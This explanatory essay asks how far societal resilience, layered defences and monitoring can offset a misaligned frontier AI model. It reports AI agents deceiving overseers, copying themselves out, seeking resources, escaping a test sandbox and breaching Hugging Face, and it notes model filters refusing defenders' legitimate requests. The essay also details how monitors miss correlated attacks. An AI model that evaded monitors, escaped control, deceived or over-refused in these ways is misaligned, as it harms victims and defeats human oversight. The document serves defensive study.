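# How far societal resilience can make up for a misaligned frontier AI model

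## Misaligned models and the defences outside them

A misaligned AI model pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. The consequences could be largest in a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time. How much of the damage from such a model can the rest of society prevent or repair? Many defences exist outside AI companies, including secure computer networks, auditors, courts, incident-response teams, rival AI systems and offline backups. Engineers and governments built most of these for other dangers.

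A model can become misaligned without anyone meaning harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, describes two ordinary ways this happens. First, a developer may reward an imperfect stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making them correct more often. Second, a model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

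Three behaviours would make a misaligned model a problem for people outside the company, rather than just a faulty product. The first is deception, in which a model conceals its aims or actions from the people who rely on it. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, describes AI agents that cheated on their assigned tasks and then altered their answers to hide it. The second is self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself to computers outside its developer's control. The clearest example so far in the *International AI Safety Report* comes from a laboratory, where a model given the opportunity copied code and weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. The researchers had presented those weights to the model as its own. The third is power-seeking, in which a model gathers resources, access or influence beyond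 what its task needs. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a retrospective on the book of that name, describe groups of agents that worked together in the summer of 2026 to acquire resources and internet access. All three writers are campaigners who think superhuman AI would kill everyone, but the episode is real, and a United Nations panel has since examined it.

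An upstream safeguard is a measure that developers apply to the model or inside their own company, such as training, testing or monitoring. This includes most of AI control, the study of how to stay safe while using a model that may be working against its users. A downstream defence acts outside the model and its developer to prevent, limit or repair harm. Defence in depth is the engineering term for using several layers of protection, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Its weak point is common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several layers at once, so how well the layers protect together depends on how independently they fail.

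### From a capability to its consequences

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) splits the path from an AI system to the damage it does into five stages, which helps identify where a downstream defence can act. Its running example is spear phishing, which means sending emails to trick a particular person into giving up access.

1. Development: someone builds an AI capability or system.
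2. Diffusion: the system becomes available to various users.
3. Use: someone uses it in a way that could cause harm, deliberately or by accident. A criminal has a model write the emails.
4. Initial harm: the first harmful event takes place. The criminal gets into an arms manufacturer's files.
5. Impact: further damage follows. The criminal sells the files to a hostile state, which copies a weapon or learns its weaknesses, and people die.

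Interventions at the first two stages modify capabilities. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or release it in steps. Adaptation covers the other three stages and takes as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. Bernardi and colleagues divide it into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. For instance, the company can hide its employees' contact details, or the law can threaten punishment. Defence lowers the chance that the use succeeds. The company can train its staff to spot phishing and let very few of them open the sensitive files. Remedy limits what happens after the thief has the files. The company might, for example, have planted false documents among the real ones.

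Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that still happens. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay that restates the framework for general readers, adds the history of the car. Road deaths began to fall around 1970 although the number of vehicles kept growing, thanks to seatbelts and crumple zones but also to speed limits, safety campaigns and changed attitudes to drink-driving. The precedent is encouraging but clearly incomplete, because a model that can plan, unlike a car, might respond to the defences against it.

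Bernardi and colleagues give several reasons for wanting more adaptation, but not all of them apply equally to a misaligned frontier model. One is that the cost of reaching a given capability falls, so supervising every developer who can reach it soon becomes impractical. Training GPT-3 took at least an estimated $4.6 million of computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Another reason is that restrictions on a model block its good uses along with the bad. Both of these concern the spread of capabilities to many people. The reason that applies best to a misaligned model is that safeguards fail. Some developers leave them off, some users remove them, and thieves can take a model's weights.

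One of the threats that Bernardi and colleagues follow along the chain is loss of control to AI decision-makers. Without anyone intending harm, institutions find AI systems more efficient than people at some decisions and hand over more of them, until AI systems may replace board members, policymakers and military commanders. This reliance grows because people find it hard to check the work of very capable systems unaided and so bring in AI auditors. The initial harm occurs when AI systems alone make high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no human can oversee them effectively. The impact may include some decisions that are much worse than a person's would have been, even if the average is better. Military systems could escalate a conflict, and people could lose the ability to manage without AI. If the systems are also misaligned, Bernardi and colleagues think the result could be an existential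 catastrophe.

For avoidance, they suggest that regulators limit automated decision-making in certain industries and government roles until the systems have proved trustworthy, much as new drugs must go through trials. Defence includes requiring human oversight of the gravest decisions, as a 2023 United States Senate bill proposed for nuclear launches. It also includes auditing AI decisions before anyone acts on them, deliberately trying to defeat those audits, and giving whistleblowers legal protection. As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles, on the model of antitrust enforcement. Shared incident reports would help institutions piece together failures too scattered for any one of them to notice.

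Bernardi and colleagues offer these measures as illustrations and make no claim about the merits of any one. Their scheme fits a misaligned frontier model poorly in several respects. They treat diffusion as something people bring about, but a model that escaped by copying itself would have spread without anyone deciding that it should. They note a related difficulty in a footnote, which is that some cases of loss of control need not involve a "user". The threat of punishment deters people and companies, but whether it could deter a model is unknown. Removing an AI decision-maker from its post works only if an agency still has the power to do it. Their list of defences also includes heavy investment in making AI systems act as people wish even where people cannot supervise them. This is alignment research, so the downstream defence would depend on the upstream safeguard whose failure it was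 supposed to cover.

### How much resilience there is

Bernardi and colleagues define a resilient society as one with a strong capacity to adapt, meaning that it repeatedly identifies risks, chooses responses, puts them in place and measures the results. Bengio and colleagues define societal resilience more broadly, as the ability of society's systems to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks and harms. For example, multi-factor authentication helps an organisation resist a cyberattack carried out with AI. If the attackers get in anyway, the organisation can absorb the attack by isolating the infected part of a segmented network while backup systems keep critical work going. It can then recover by rebuilding from storage that has no connection to the network, and reporting the incident to a competent body helps everyone else adapt.

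In most of their worked examples, as in this one, a person misuses AI, such as a hacker, a maker of fake videos or someone trying to build a biological weapon. They don't give a comparable set of measures for loss of control. The closest is human-in-the-loop design, which keeps critical functions running when an AI system fails through attack, error or unexpected behaviour.

Overall, they judge current resilience efforts to be "uneven and largely untested". Incident response in cybersecurity is fairly mature, but tools for detecting AI-generated content are not, and there is little concrete evidence on whether most measures work against AI-related harm. Systems also depend on one another in ways that planners miss. After Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to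 work.

Funders have begun to invest in resilience. The OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion to causes that include technical solutions for AI resilience, and the UK AI Security Institute offered seed grants worth up to £4 million in total for projects to safeguard societal systems. Bengio and colleagues still call the known investments small relative to spending on AI, noting that private investment in generative AI reached $33.9 billion in 2024. One reason for the low funding is that resilience benefits everybody a little, so no single company or agency has much reason to pay for it.

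In the same report, loss of control means that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Bengio and colleagues distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human control, from a passive one, in which people surrender it through over-reliance. The decision-makers in the earlier example mostly fit the passive form. The active form requires that a system has the capabilities to undermine control, that it has a propensity to use them to do so, and that people have deployed it where it has the opportunity. The third condition matters most for outside defences because it covers the permissions a system holds, the resources it can reach and the importance of the infrastructure it touches, all of which society can change without knowing what goes on inside the model.

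Early in 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence from before December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The situation had changed by September 2026, according to *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a statement from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up. That summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not find the uncertainty reassuring.

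The panel also uses a looser definition, under which people have lost control of an autonomous AI system when they can no longer rely on being able to steer it, limit it or shut it down. This definition includes brief losses of control. The stricter definition, which requires that regaining control be extremely hard or impossible, is better for studying resilience because outside defences succeed largely by keeping a temporary loss from becoming permanent.

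### Why the question is disputed

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, want a broad portfolio of defences against AI risk, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and say it must become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they think aligning a few companies' models cannot be enough. They also think the pace at which AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast AI progresses.

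Kapoor and Narayanan had made the case at greater length in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of most hands. Nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable, they say, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. A policy that relies on one chokepoint fails when someone gets around it, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. Their best evidence is from software security. For years, free automated tools have found flaws at a scale no human could match. Attackers could download these tools too, but defenders still did well because they had deeper access to the systems being tested and could fix the flaws they found. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition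 was rough, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly defended today.

The attacker in that story is a person, and the defender can use the same tool. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner proposes a similar strategy. It relies on the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability, during which defenders can prepare. The buffer gives defenders a real advantage against criminals who have to wait for last year's capabilities to become cheap. If the frontier model is itself the attacker, the buffer disappears. Defenders would face the newest capability as soon as it appeared, perhaps with help from older models or from the system they have reason to distrust.

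Critics of the resilience view argue that defences built for human misuse may not hold against the strongest AI system. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, ending with models so capable that every estimate of what AI cannot do becomes "moot". The UN panel makes no such forecast, but considers it an open question whether today's safeguards will hold against agents that know how the safeguards work and can plan around them.

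Advocates of resilience reply, fairly, that many defences work whoever the attacker is. A laboratory supplier that screens orders for dangerous DNA can refuse one from a terrorist or an AI model, and a hospital with offline backups can restore its records after an attack by either. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise this point. But a strong enough attack may still defeat such defences, and the two sides disagree mainly about how large a gap in capability the defences can withstand. There is no general answer, which is a reason to consider each case separately.

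The seven cases below are ordered roughly by how likely outside defences are to catch the failure, from most to least likely. The first three are the Hugging Face intrusion, escaped copies that must pay for their own computing, and a wargame about a rogue AI. The other four are a plan to harden infrastructure against a stronger attacker, a deceptive model in wide use, a disputed takeover scenario, and a slow and lawful shift of power to AI systems that might never set off an alarm.

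## How layers of defence combine and fail together

Outside defences make up for a misaligned model if they keep expected harm from rising when upstream safeguards fail. Expected harm is the chance that a model attempts something harmful, multiplied by the chance that every layer of defence misses the attempt and by the damage a missed attempt causes. For example, suppose the chance of a serious attempt in a given year is 2%, the layers together miss 10% of attempts, and an attempt that gets through costs $100 billion. Expected harm is then $200 million a year. If upstream safeguards get worse and the chance of an attempt doubles to 4%, society can bring expected harm back to $200 million by halving the chance of a miss, or by halving the damage with better backups and faster repair.

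Halving the miss rate offsets a doubling of attempts only if the two kinds of failure are independent. The miss rate should be the rate for attempts that actually happen, and whatever made attempts more common may also have changed it. For example, attempts may have doubled because newer models conceal their aims better and more of them pass their developers' tests. The same skill could help them deceive outside auditors, raising the miss rate from 10% to 20%. Expected harm would then quadruple to $800 million, and halving the miss rate would reduce it only to $400 million. The damage figure needs similar care, because the attempts that get through may be worse than the average attempt.

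### Common causes

If each of *n* layers misses an attack with probability *m*, and the layers fail independently, they all miss it with probability *m*ⁿ. Much of the enthusiasm for defence in depth rests on this rule, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), everyone recommends layers and "nobody says what a layer is worth". Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare a single safety technique that fails 1% of the time with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if they fail independently, but 10% if they always fail in the same conditions, in which case the single technique is the better choice.

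Real layers fall somewhere between these extremes. A simple formula covers the range:

P = c + (1 − c)mⁿ

P is the chance that every layer misses an attack. A common cause defeats all the layers at once with probability *c*. Otherwise, each layer fails independently with probability *m*. The table gives P for an illustrative *m* of 20%.

| Number of layers | c = 0 | c = 1% | c = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
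| 1 | 20% | 20.8% | 28% |
| 2 | 4% | 5.0% | 13.6% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 1.2% | 10.1% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 1.0% | 10.0% |

With no common cause of failure, four layers let through 0.16% of attacks, and a fifth layer cuts that to 0.032%. With a 10% chance of a common cause, four layers let through about 10.1%, and a fifth barely helps. Adding layers cannot bring the risk below *c*, the chance of a common cause. Halving *c* would cut the four-layer figure to about 5.2%, so a defender should look for what the layers share before adding another.

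Testing the layers one at a time will not reveal the problem. In the right-hand column, each layer tested alone misses 28% of attacks. Multiplying the four miss rates together would suggest that 0.6% of attacks get past all four layers, but the true figure is 10.1%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how far some real safeguards are from failing independently. The safeguards checked actions that an AI agent proposed, such as deleting a database. One was a set of 174 rules that searched the text of an action for known patterns. The others were AI judges, language models that read the action and gave a verdict. The test set had 1,119 actions, of which 560 deserved blocking. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these 560. If their failures were independent, both would have missed 1.1%, but both missed 5.2%. The rules alone missed more than either judge, 13.4%, but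 the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%, very close to the 1.4% that independence predicts.

Fitting the formula to the two judges gives a *c* of about 4.8%, which would account for nearly half of each judge's misses. On that estimate, a third judge of the same kind would lower the joint miss rate only from 5.2% to about 4.9%. Yang expresses the overlap as the number of independent layers a combination is equivalent to, which was between 1.2 and 1.6 for any two judges and between 1.8 and 2.1 for the rules plus a judge.

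Judges can miss the same harmful actions without sharing a flaw, because some actions are hard to recognise. Difficulty explains between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap, depending on the method of measurement. The study also found that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor guide to what it adds to the other layers. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but stacks of three judges already caught all of those actions.

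These were written test cases, and no attacker adapted to the defences. A misaligned model might adapt, and Yang warns against relying on the apparent independence of rules and judges if it does. Even without an attacker, the rules missed more than half of the harmful actions in a field they were not written for. In that field, the rules and a judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

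Layers of defence that look separate can fail together for mundane reasons, such as depending on the same setting. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, one setting switched off both the filters and the logging that would have revealed that they were off. Nobody could find the gap later without going back to the raw transcripts. Anthropic had a model search them, and staff then read the 62 high-risk conversations that had come from neither the company's own teams nor deliberate safety testing. They found no clearly concerning misuse.

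### What alignment techniques have in common

Dung and Mai ask whether the techniques developers use to align a model would fail in the same circumstances. They take seven techniques and seven general conditions under which a technique might fail, and reason through the combinations.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. A second technique replaces some or all of the human ratings with ratings from an AI system. Weak-to-strong training uses a weaker supervisor to teach a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that all three could fail in five of the seven conditions:

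- capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly;
- a model learns early in training to pretend that it is aligned;
- narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, spreads into bad behaviour of many other kinds;
- checking a piece of work is not much easier than doing it;
- a model draws dangerous general lessons from its alignment training.

Collusion between AI systems could defeat the last two of the three techniques as well. Developers' refusal to make sacrifices for safety is the only condition that threatens none of the three, because these techniques require little sacrifice. More demanding proposals are vulnerable to that refusal but less vulnerable to the other conditions. For example, Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own, avoids most of the failure conditions. However, it would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the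 foreseeable future, so companies have little reason to build it.

The most promising pair in the analysis is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge, and representation engineering, which finds and adjusts the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Each covers most of the other's weaknesses, and dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. But as far as Dung and Mai knew, nobody had yet demonstrated debate in a highly capable general model.

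They call the exercise "highly exploratory and uncertain", which is fair. Counting shared conditions does not give a value for *c* because it ignores how likely each condition is. If early deception never occurs, it doesn't matter how many techniques it would defeat. The analysis is more useful as a warning against adding up the cheap techniques as though they were separate protections.

Dung and Mai leave out monitoring and governance to keep their analysis focused, but they consider both promising additions because they differ importantly from the seven techniques. Their view is encouraging for downstream defences and often plausible. For example, how a model generalises from its training has no bearing on whether a hospital can restore its records from an offline backup. But some of the conditions that can make the seven techniques fail also affect defences outside the developer. An auditor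 who cannot easily check a model's work has the same difficulty as the people who rated it in training. Collusion between AI systems threatens any institution that uses one to supervise another. A sudden jump in capability may leave outside defenders less prepared than the developer, which at least knows that it has trained a new model.

### Repeated checks by one monitor

Adding layers of defence by repeating the same check can achieve little, though it might be inexpensive. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, reports that Anthropic ran its automated monitoring ten times on each of 40 specially designed simulated attacks. The monitoring missed about 20 of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only 8 in all ten.

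The results would look very different if the trials had been independent. The remaining 12 attacks must each have set off the monitoring between one and nine times, so its average catch rate per trial was between 23% and 47%. (Axios gives an overall figure of 50%, which matches the share of attacks that the monitoring caught at least once.) At a catch rate of 23%, an attack would have about a 7% chance (0.77¹⁰) of escaping ten independent trials, so about 3 of the 40 would never be caught. At 47%, the expected number is less than one. Independent trials would also almost never catch the same attack all ten times.

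For 28 of the 40 attacks, all ten trials gave the same result. The monitor tended to catch the same attacks and miss the same others each time, so running it again rarely changed the outcome.

Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the share that escaped does not show how often attacks in general would escape. In its risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives catch rates of 91% to 100% on several easier sets of cases. A high average can still hide a blind spot. The blogger thezvi makes this point in *Anthropic Risk Report* about a later version of the company's monitoring, in which a second stage removes false alarms but also discards many real ones. According to thezvi, enough real alarms remain to expose a problem if the losses are more or less random, but losses that follow a predictable pattern are a real problem.

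Whether a monitor's misses are random or systematic matters most when a model misbehaves repeatedly. If a monitor misses half of all attempts at random, the chance that it misses five in a row is about 3%, so a persistent model will probably be caught. If it instead misses every attempt of a certain kind, a model that keeps to that kind can continue undetected indefinitely. Outside defences are most useful in the second case, provided that they rely on different evidence, such as money transfers or changes to files.

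### The race between detection and harm

Defenders who miss an attack at first may still catch it later. Whether that is good enough depends on how quickly the harm becomes permanent. Let *D* be the average time from the start of an attack until defenders contain it, and *H* the time after which the harm is irreversible. If defenders have the same chance of containing the attack on each day that it continues, the chance that they are too late is

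P(too late) = exp(−H/D)

With an illustrative average containment time (*D*) of 7 days, defenders are too late about 1.4% of the time if harm becomes irreversible at 30 days, and about 65% of the time if it does at 3 days. To reduce the risk in the three-day case to 1%, they would need to contain attacks in about 16 hours on average.

Society can reduce the risk by shortening *D* or lengthening *H*. Better detection and practised response teams shorten *D*. Offline backups, spare equipment and waiting periods before large payments lengthen *H*, because they keep the damage reversible for longer. In the three-day case, either halving *D* or doubling *H* lowers the risk from 65% to 42%. Lengthening *H* has the advantage that it can work even if nobody understands the attacker.

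Developers make a similar distinction about their own monitoring, much of which happens after the event. In its April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic calls such monitoring a significant layer of defence against "the threats that we can recover from". It helps much less against threats that do their damage in one step.

In practice, *D* varies enormously. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began requiring staff who receive an alert to pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes, according to Axios. If containment took half an hour on average, defenders would be too late only about 0.25% of the time, even if harm became irreversible after three hours. But *D* also includes the time between the start of the attack and the alert, which the 30-minute limit doesn't cover.

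The wait for an alert can be far longer. In 2026, Anthropic's models compromised the systems of three outside organisations during testing, and the earliest of these incidents took place in April. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach after discovering the incidents had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found another incident, from January, that a first scan of its records had missed. The model did not try to conceal the evidence in any of these incidents. One slow discovery does not establish an average, but with a *D* of 200 days, defenders would be too late about 86% of the time against harm that takes 30 days.

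The formula also understates the risk by assuming that every attack is eventually noticed. If there is a 10% chance that nobody ever notices, the 1.4% risk in the 30-day case becomes about 11%. But the formula can overstate the risk too, because many attacks become more conspicuous as they grow, so the daily chance of containment may rise with time.

### When the overseer is a whole society

AI control begins by assuming that the model may be hostile, an approach that *Back to Basics* (2026) traces to a 2023 paper by Greenblatt and colleagues. Nearly all later methods rely on a second, weaker model that the developer trusts. The trusted model reads some record of what the stronger one does and scores how suspicious that record looks. A high score can trigger an audit, a transfer of the decision to someone else, or another attempt by the stronger model. The safety of the arrangement therefore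 depends on how well the trusted model monitors the stronger one.

Societies are in roughly the position of that weaker overseer, and their most obvious advantage is their number of observers. If 100 organisations encounter a misaligned model and each independently has a 5% chance of noticing something wrong, the chance that none of them notices is only 0.6%. But if each relies on one of five monitoring products, and each product raises the alarm for all its customers or for none, the 100 organisations amount to only five observers, and the chance that nobody notices rises to 77%. These numbers are illustrative, but the second case is closer to how organisations buy software.

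Different products may not be very independent either. Knight and Leveson found decades ago that separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes two recent studies that found the same problem in programs written by AI. In the larger one, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their failures had been independent. Across many pairs of models, errors also become more alike as the models become more capable, and a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. An institution that upgrades its AI auditor may therefore make the auditor less independent while improving its capability.

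Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested the question directly for monitors by having 24 freely available models look for hidden flaws that much stronger models had planted in computer programs. The better the monitors were at this, the more they agreed with one another, and the less a panel of them outperformed its best member. Mixing models from different developers made no measurable difference. Some of the agreement is healthy, since two good monitors will both find a real flaw, and the experiment covered only one kind of sabotage. Still, Jha's results suggest that a buyer of AI monitors would gain more from a better monitor than from a variety of them. Yang's rules gained more from being a different kind of check, which suggests that society's best layers may be those without an AI model.

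The greatest loss of independence comes when many institutions use the misaligned model itself. Anthropic accepts that models which rarely misbehave can help to supervise others, provided that their alignment failures are independent. It distinguishes models that misbehave only in particular situations from coherently misaligned ones, which pursue the same wrong aims almost everywhere. If a coherently misaligned model guards a bank, a power company and the regulator of both, their defences amount to a single layer, and the model's copies might cooperate. Anthropic also expects this type to be easier to discover during testing, because it would misbehave in so many situations. This is somewhat reassuring, but it relies on testing, a safeguard upstream of societal resilience.

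Society is also slower than a monitor inside a company, and it has trouble combining what its members know. In the example of 100 independent organisations, if only one in five of those that notice something reports it, the chance that no report arrives rises from 0.6% to 37%. Organisations may also pass a suspicious case to somebody else and consider it dealt with. Yang's study had a small version of this problem, because some of the AI judges asked for human review instead of blocking an action. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether such a request counted as a catch.

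Human reviewers also have limits. Anthropic employees often see the commands an AI agent proposes before they run, but pay little attention to them. Anthropic thinks this is because almost none of the commands are malicious. If people across society approve thousands of harmless AI actions for every harmful one, we should expect them to pay little attention too, and adding more approvers won't necessarily fix this.

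Many of society's defences work no matter who the attacker is. They can fail under very different conditions from a company's monitor, as long as institutions do not let the same model run them.

It is hard to measure how well the layers of defence would combine. A developer can stage 40 attacks and count how many its monitor misses, but nobody can run that test on a whole society. Estimates of a society's miss rates, shared causes of failure and response times therefore depend heavily on real incidents, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026.

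## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems over the weekend of 11 and 12 July 2026. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off the filters that normally block hacking to measure the agents' full ability. The test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, and nobody had told the agents to attack another company.

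Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with its safeguards on. The other was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of three outside researchers whom OpenAI let examine the agents' records.

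Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in training begin to leave one another messages on an OpenAI server |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; an OpenAI team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym test, which they allow to continue |
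| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken over the server, and shut it down |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents regain internet access |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last action that Hugging Face could reconstruct |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an autonomous agent, model unknown |
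| 19 July, 12:03 | A security alert at OpenAI starts an investigation of its own network |
| 20 July | The two companies compare evidence and connect the incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside researchers publish their reports |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses its most advanced training after another escape |

OpenAI therefore had its first warning more than six weeks before the break-in. At least one team knew that agents that were supposed to work alone were communicating and getting online. But the people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their importance. They treated the problem as a compromised server, so they fixed the flaws they had found and rebuilt the server. Agents were back on the internet within about a day of the tests resuming.

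### What the agents took

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between 9 and 13 July, according to the company's technical timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Some of these actions took place outside Hugging Face, because the agents first took over an application on another company's platform and worked from there. The agents took 7,677 actions, more than two-fifths of the total, on Saturday 11 July, according to the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

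The agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and took complete control of at least one machine. They went from a single compromised process to administrator-level access in several computer clusters in less than 13 hours. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, databases and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with ExploitGym or a related benchmark, and the only customer records were technical data about search queries. Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models, datasets or applications on its site, and it checked that the software it distributes was clean. The agents modified one private code repository and proposed a change to it, but the change never reached a product.

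Hugging Face could make the stolen credentials useless by replacing them, but it could not undo the copying of its code. Agents had also put some private data into public datasets. The company was lucky that the intruder's owner wanted to help with the clean-up.

### Who noticed first

OpenAI's staff were the first to see agents misbehaving, but Hugging Face was the first to discover the intrusion. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI (2026) credited its own security team with finding the activity internally, which is accurate only for what the agents did on OpenAI's network. The alert that began OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack and nearly six days after the last action it recorded.

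According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to separate real threats from everyday noise in its security signals, and several signals taken together revealed the attack. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, puts the detection "earlier this week", which suggests Monday the 13th. By then the agents had been inside for a whole weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, so the weekend probably slowed the company down.

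Hugging Face responded with ordinary security measures. Staff closed the flaws that had let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines and cancelled the stolen credentials. They also brought in outside investigators and reported the attack to the police. They could do all of this without knowing who or what the attacker was, which is good evidence that many defences work against both people and AI systems.

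About 58 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's secrets and the last recorded action. This is an uncertain guide to how long a competent company needs to contain an AI intruder, for two reasons. First, the agents adapted to the response. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes an intruder that changed routes and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. Second, the attack may have been fading anyway. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons that the outside researchers could not establish, and activity declined afterwards. Hugging Face's defenders helped to end the intrusion, but they faced fewer agents on Monday than on Saturday, and containment might have taken longer if the number had not fallen.

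An intruder can do a lot between an alert and the response to it. On 19 July, OpenAI staff began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alarm. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator's control of a research cluster. The secrets included credentials for sensors belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these to stop the tool from detecting them, but an intruder that wanted to stay hidden would have had an obvious reason to try.

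### How the companies identified the attacker

Hugging Face knew from the pattern of activity that the intruder was an autonomous agent, but did not know which model it used. It thought the model could be either a commercial one with its safeguards defeated or a freely available one. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, was worried about its data and got in touch after the disclosure to ask whether it was affected.

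OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated the same incident separately until 20 July. OpenAI, while investigating its own network, had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them during its response to the attack, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account.

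Identification took a week from the end of the attack, even though the two companies were willing to share evidence. Schneier thinks that if the model had been Chinese, the result would have been an international crisis. In such a crisis, a week of not knowing where the attack came from could itself be dangerous. The wargame discussed later covers this problem.

### Defenders and their AI suppliers

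Hugging Face had more than 17,000 records to analyze and first submitted them to leading models through commercial services. The suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a victim from a hacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a publicly downloadable model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. With the model's help, it reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the days it would normally have expected. Reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese model after other models' services blocked its requests are therefore correct, but its disclosure does not name the suppliers or say that they were American.

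The suppliers' filters still applied to Hugging Face, even though OpenAI had switched off its own filters for the agents that broke in. Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. Filters that stop criminals will sometimes also stop the people responding to their attacks, because both groups submit much the same material. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a capable model in advance and have it ready on their own machines.

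Because Hugging Face ran the model itself, the stolen credentials and the evidence also stayed inside the company. This matters more when the attacker is a frontier model. Hugging Face did not know at the time whose model had broken in, so if it had used a commercial service, it could have sent its evidence to the attacker's own developer, to be analyzed by a closely related model. In this case the developer meant no harm, and the worst result might have been some embarrassment. But a defender who suspects that a widely used model is misaligned cannot safely use that model to investigate.

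OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for helping security teams use its models for defence. This should reduce the refusals, but Hugging Face still depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reports that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". His company makes money from openly shared models, so he has an interest in saying this, but the incident does support him. Access alone may not be enough for every defender, though. Hugging Face had the staff and computers to switch models during an emergency, but a hospital or water company probably would not, and would need to arrange help beforehand.

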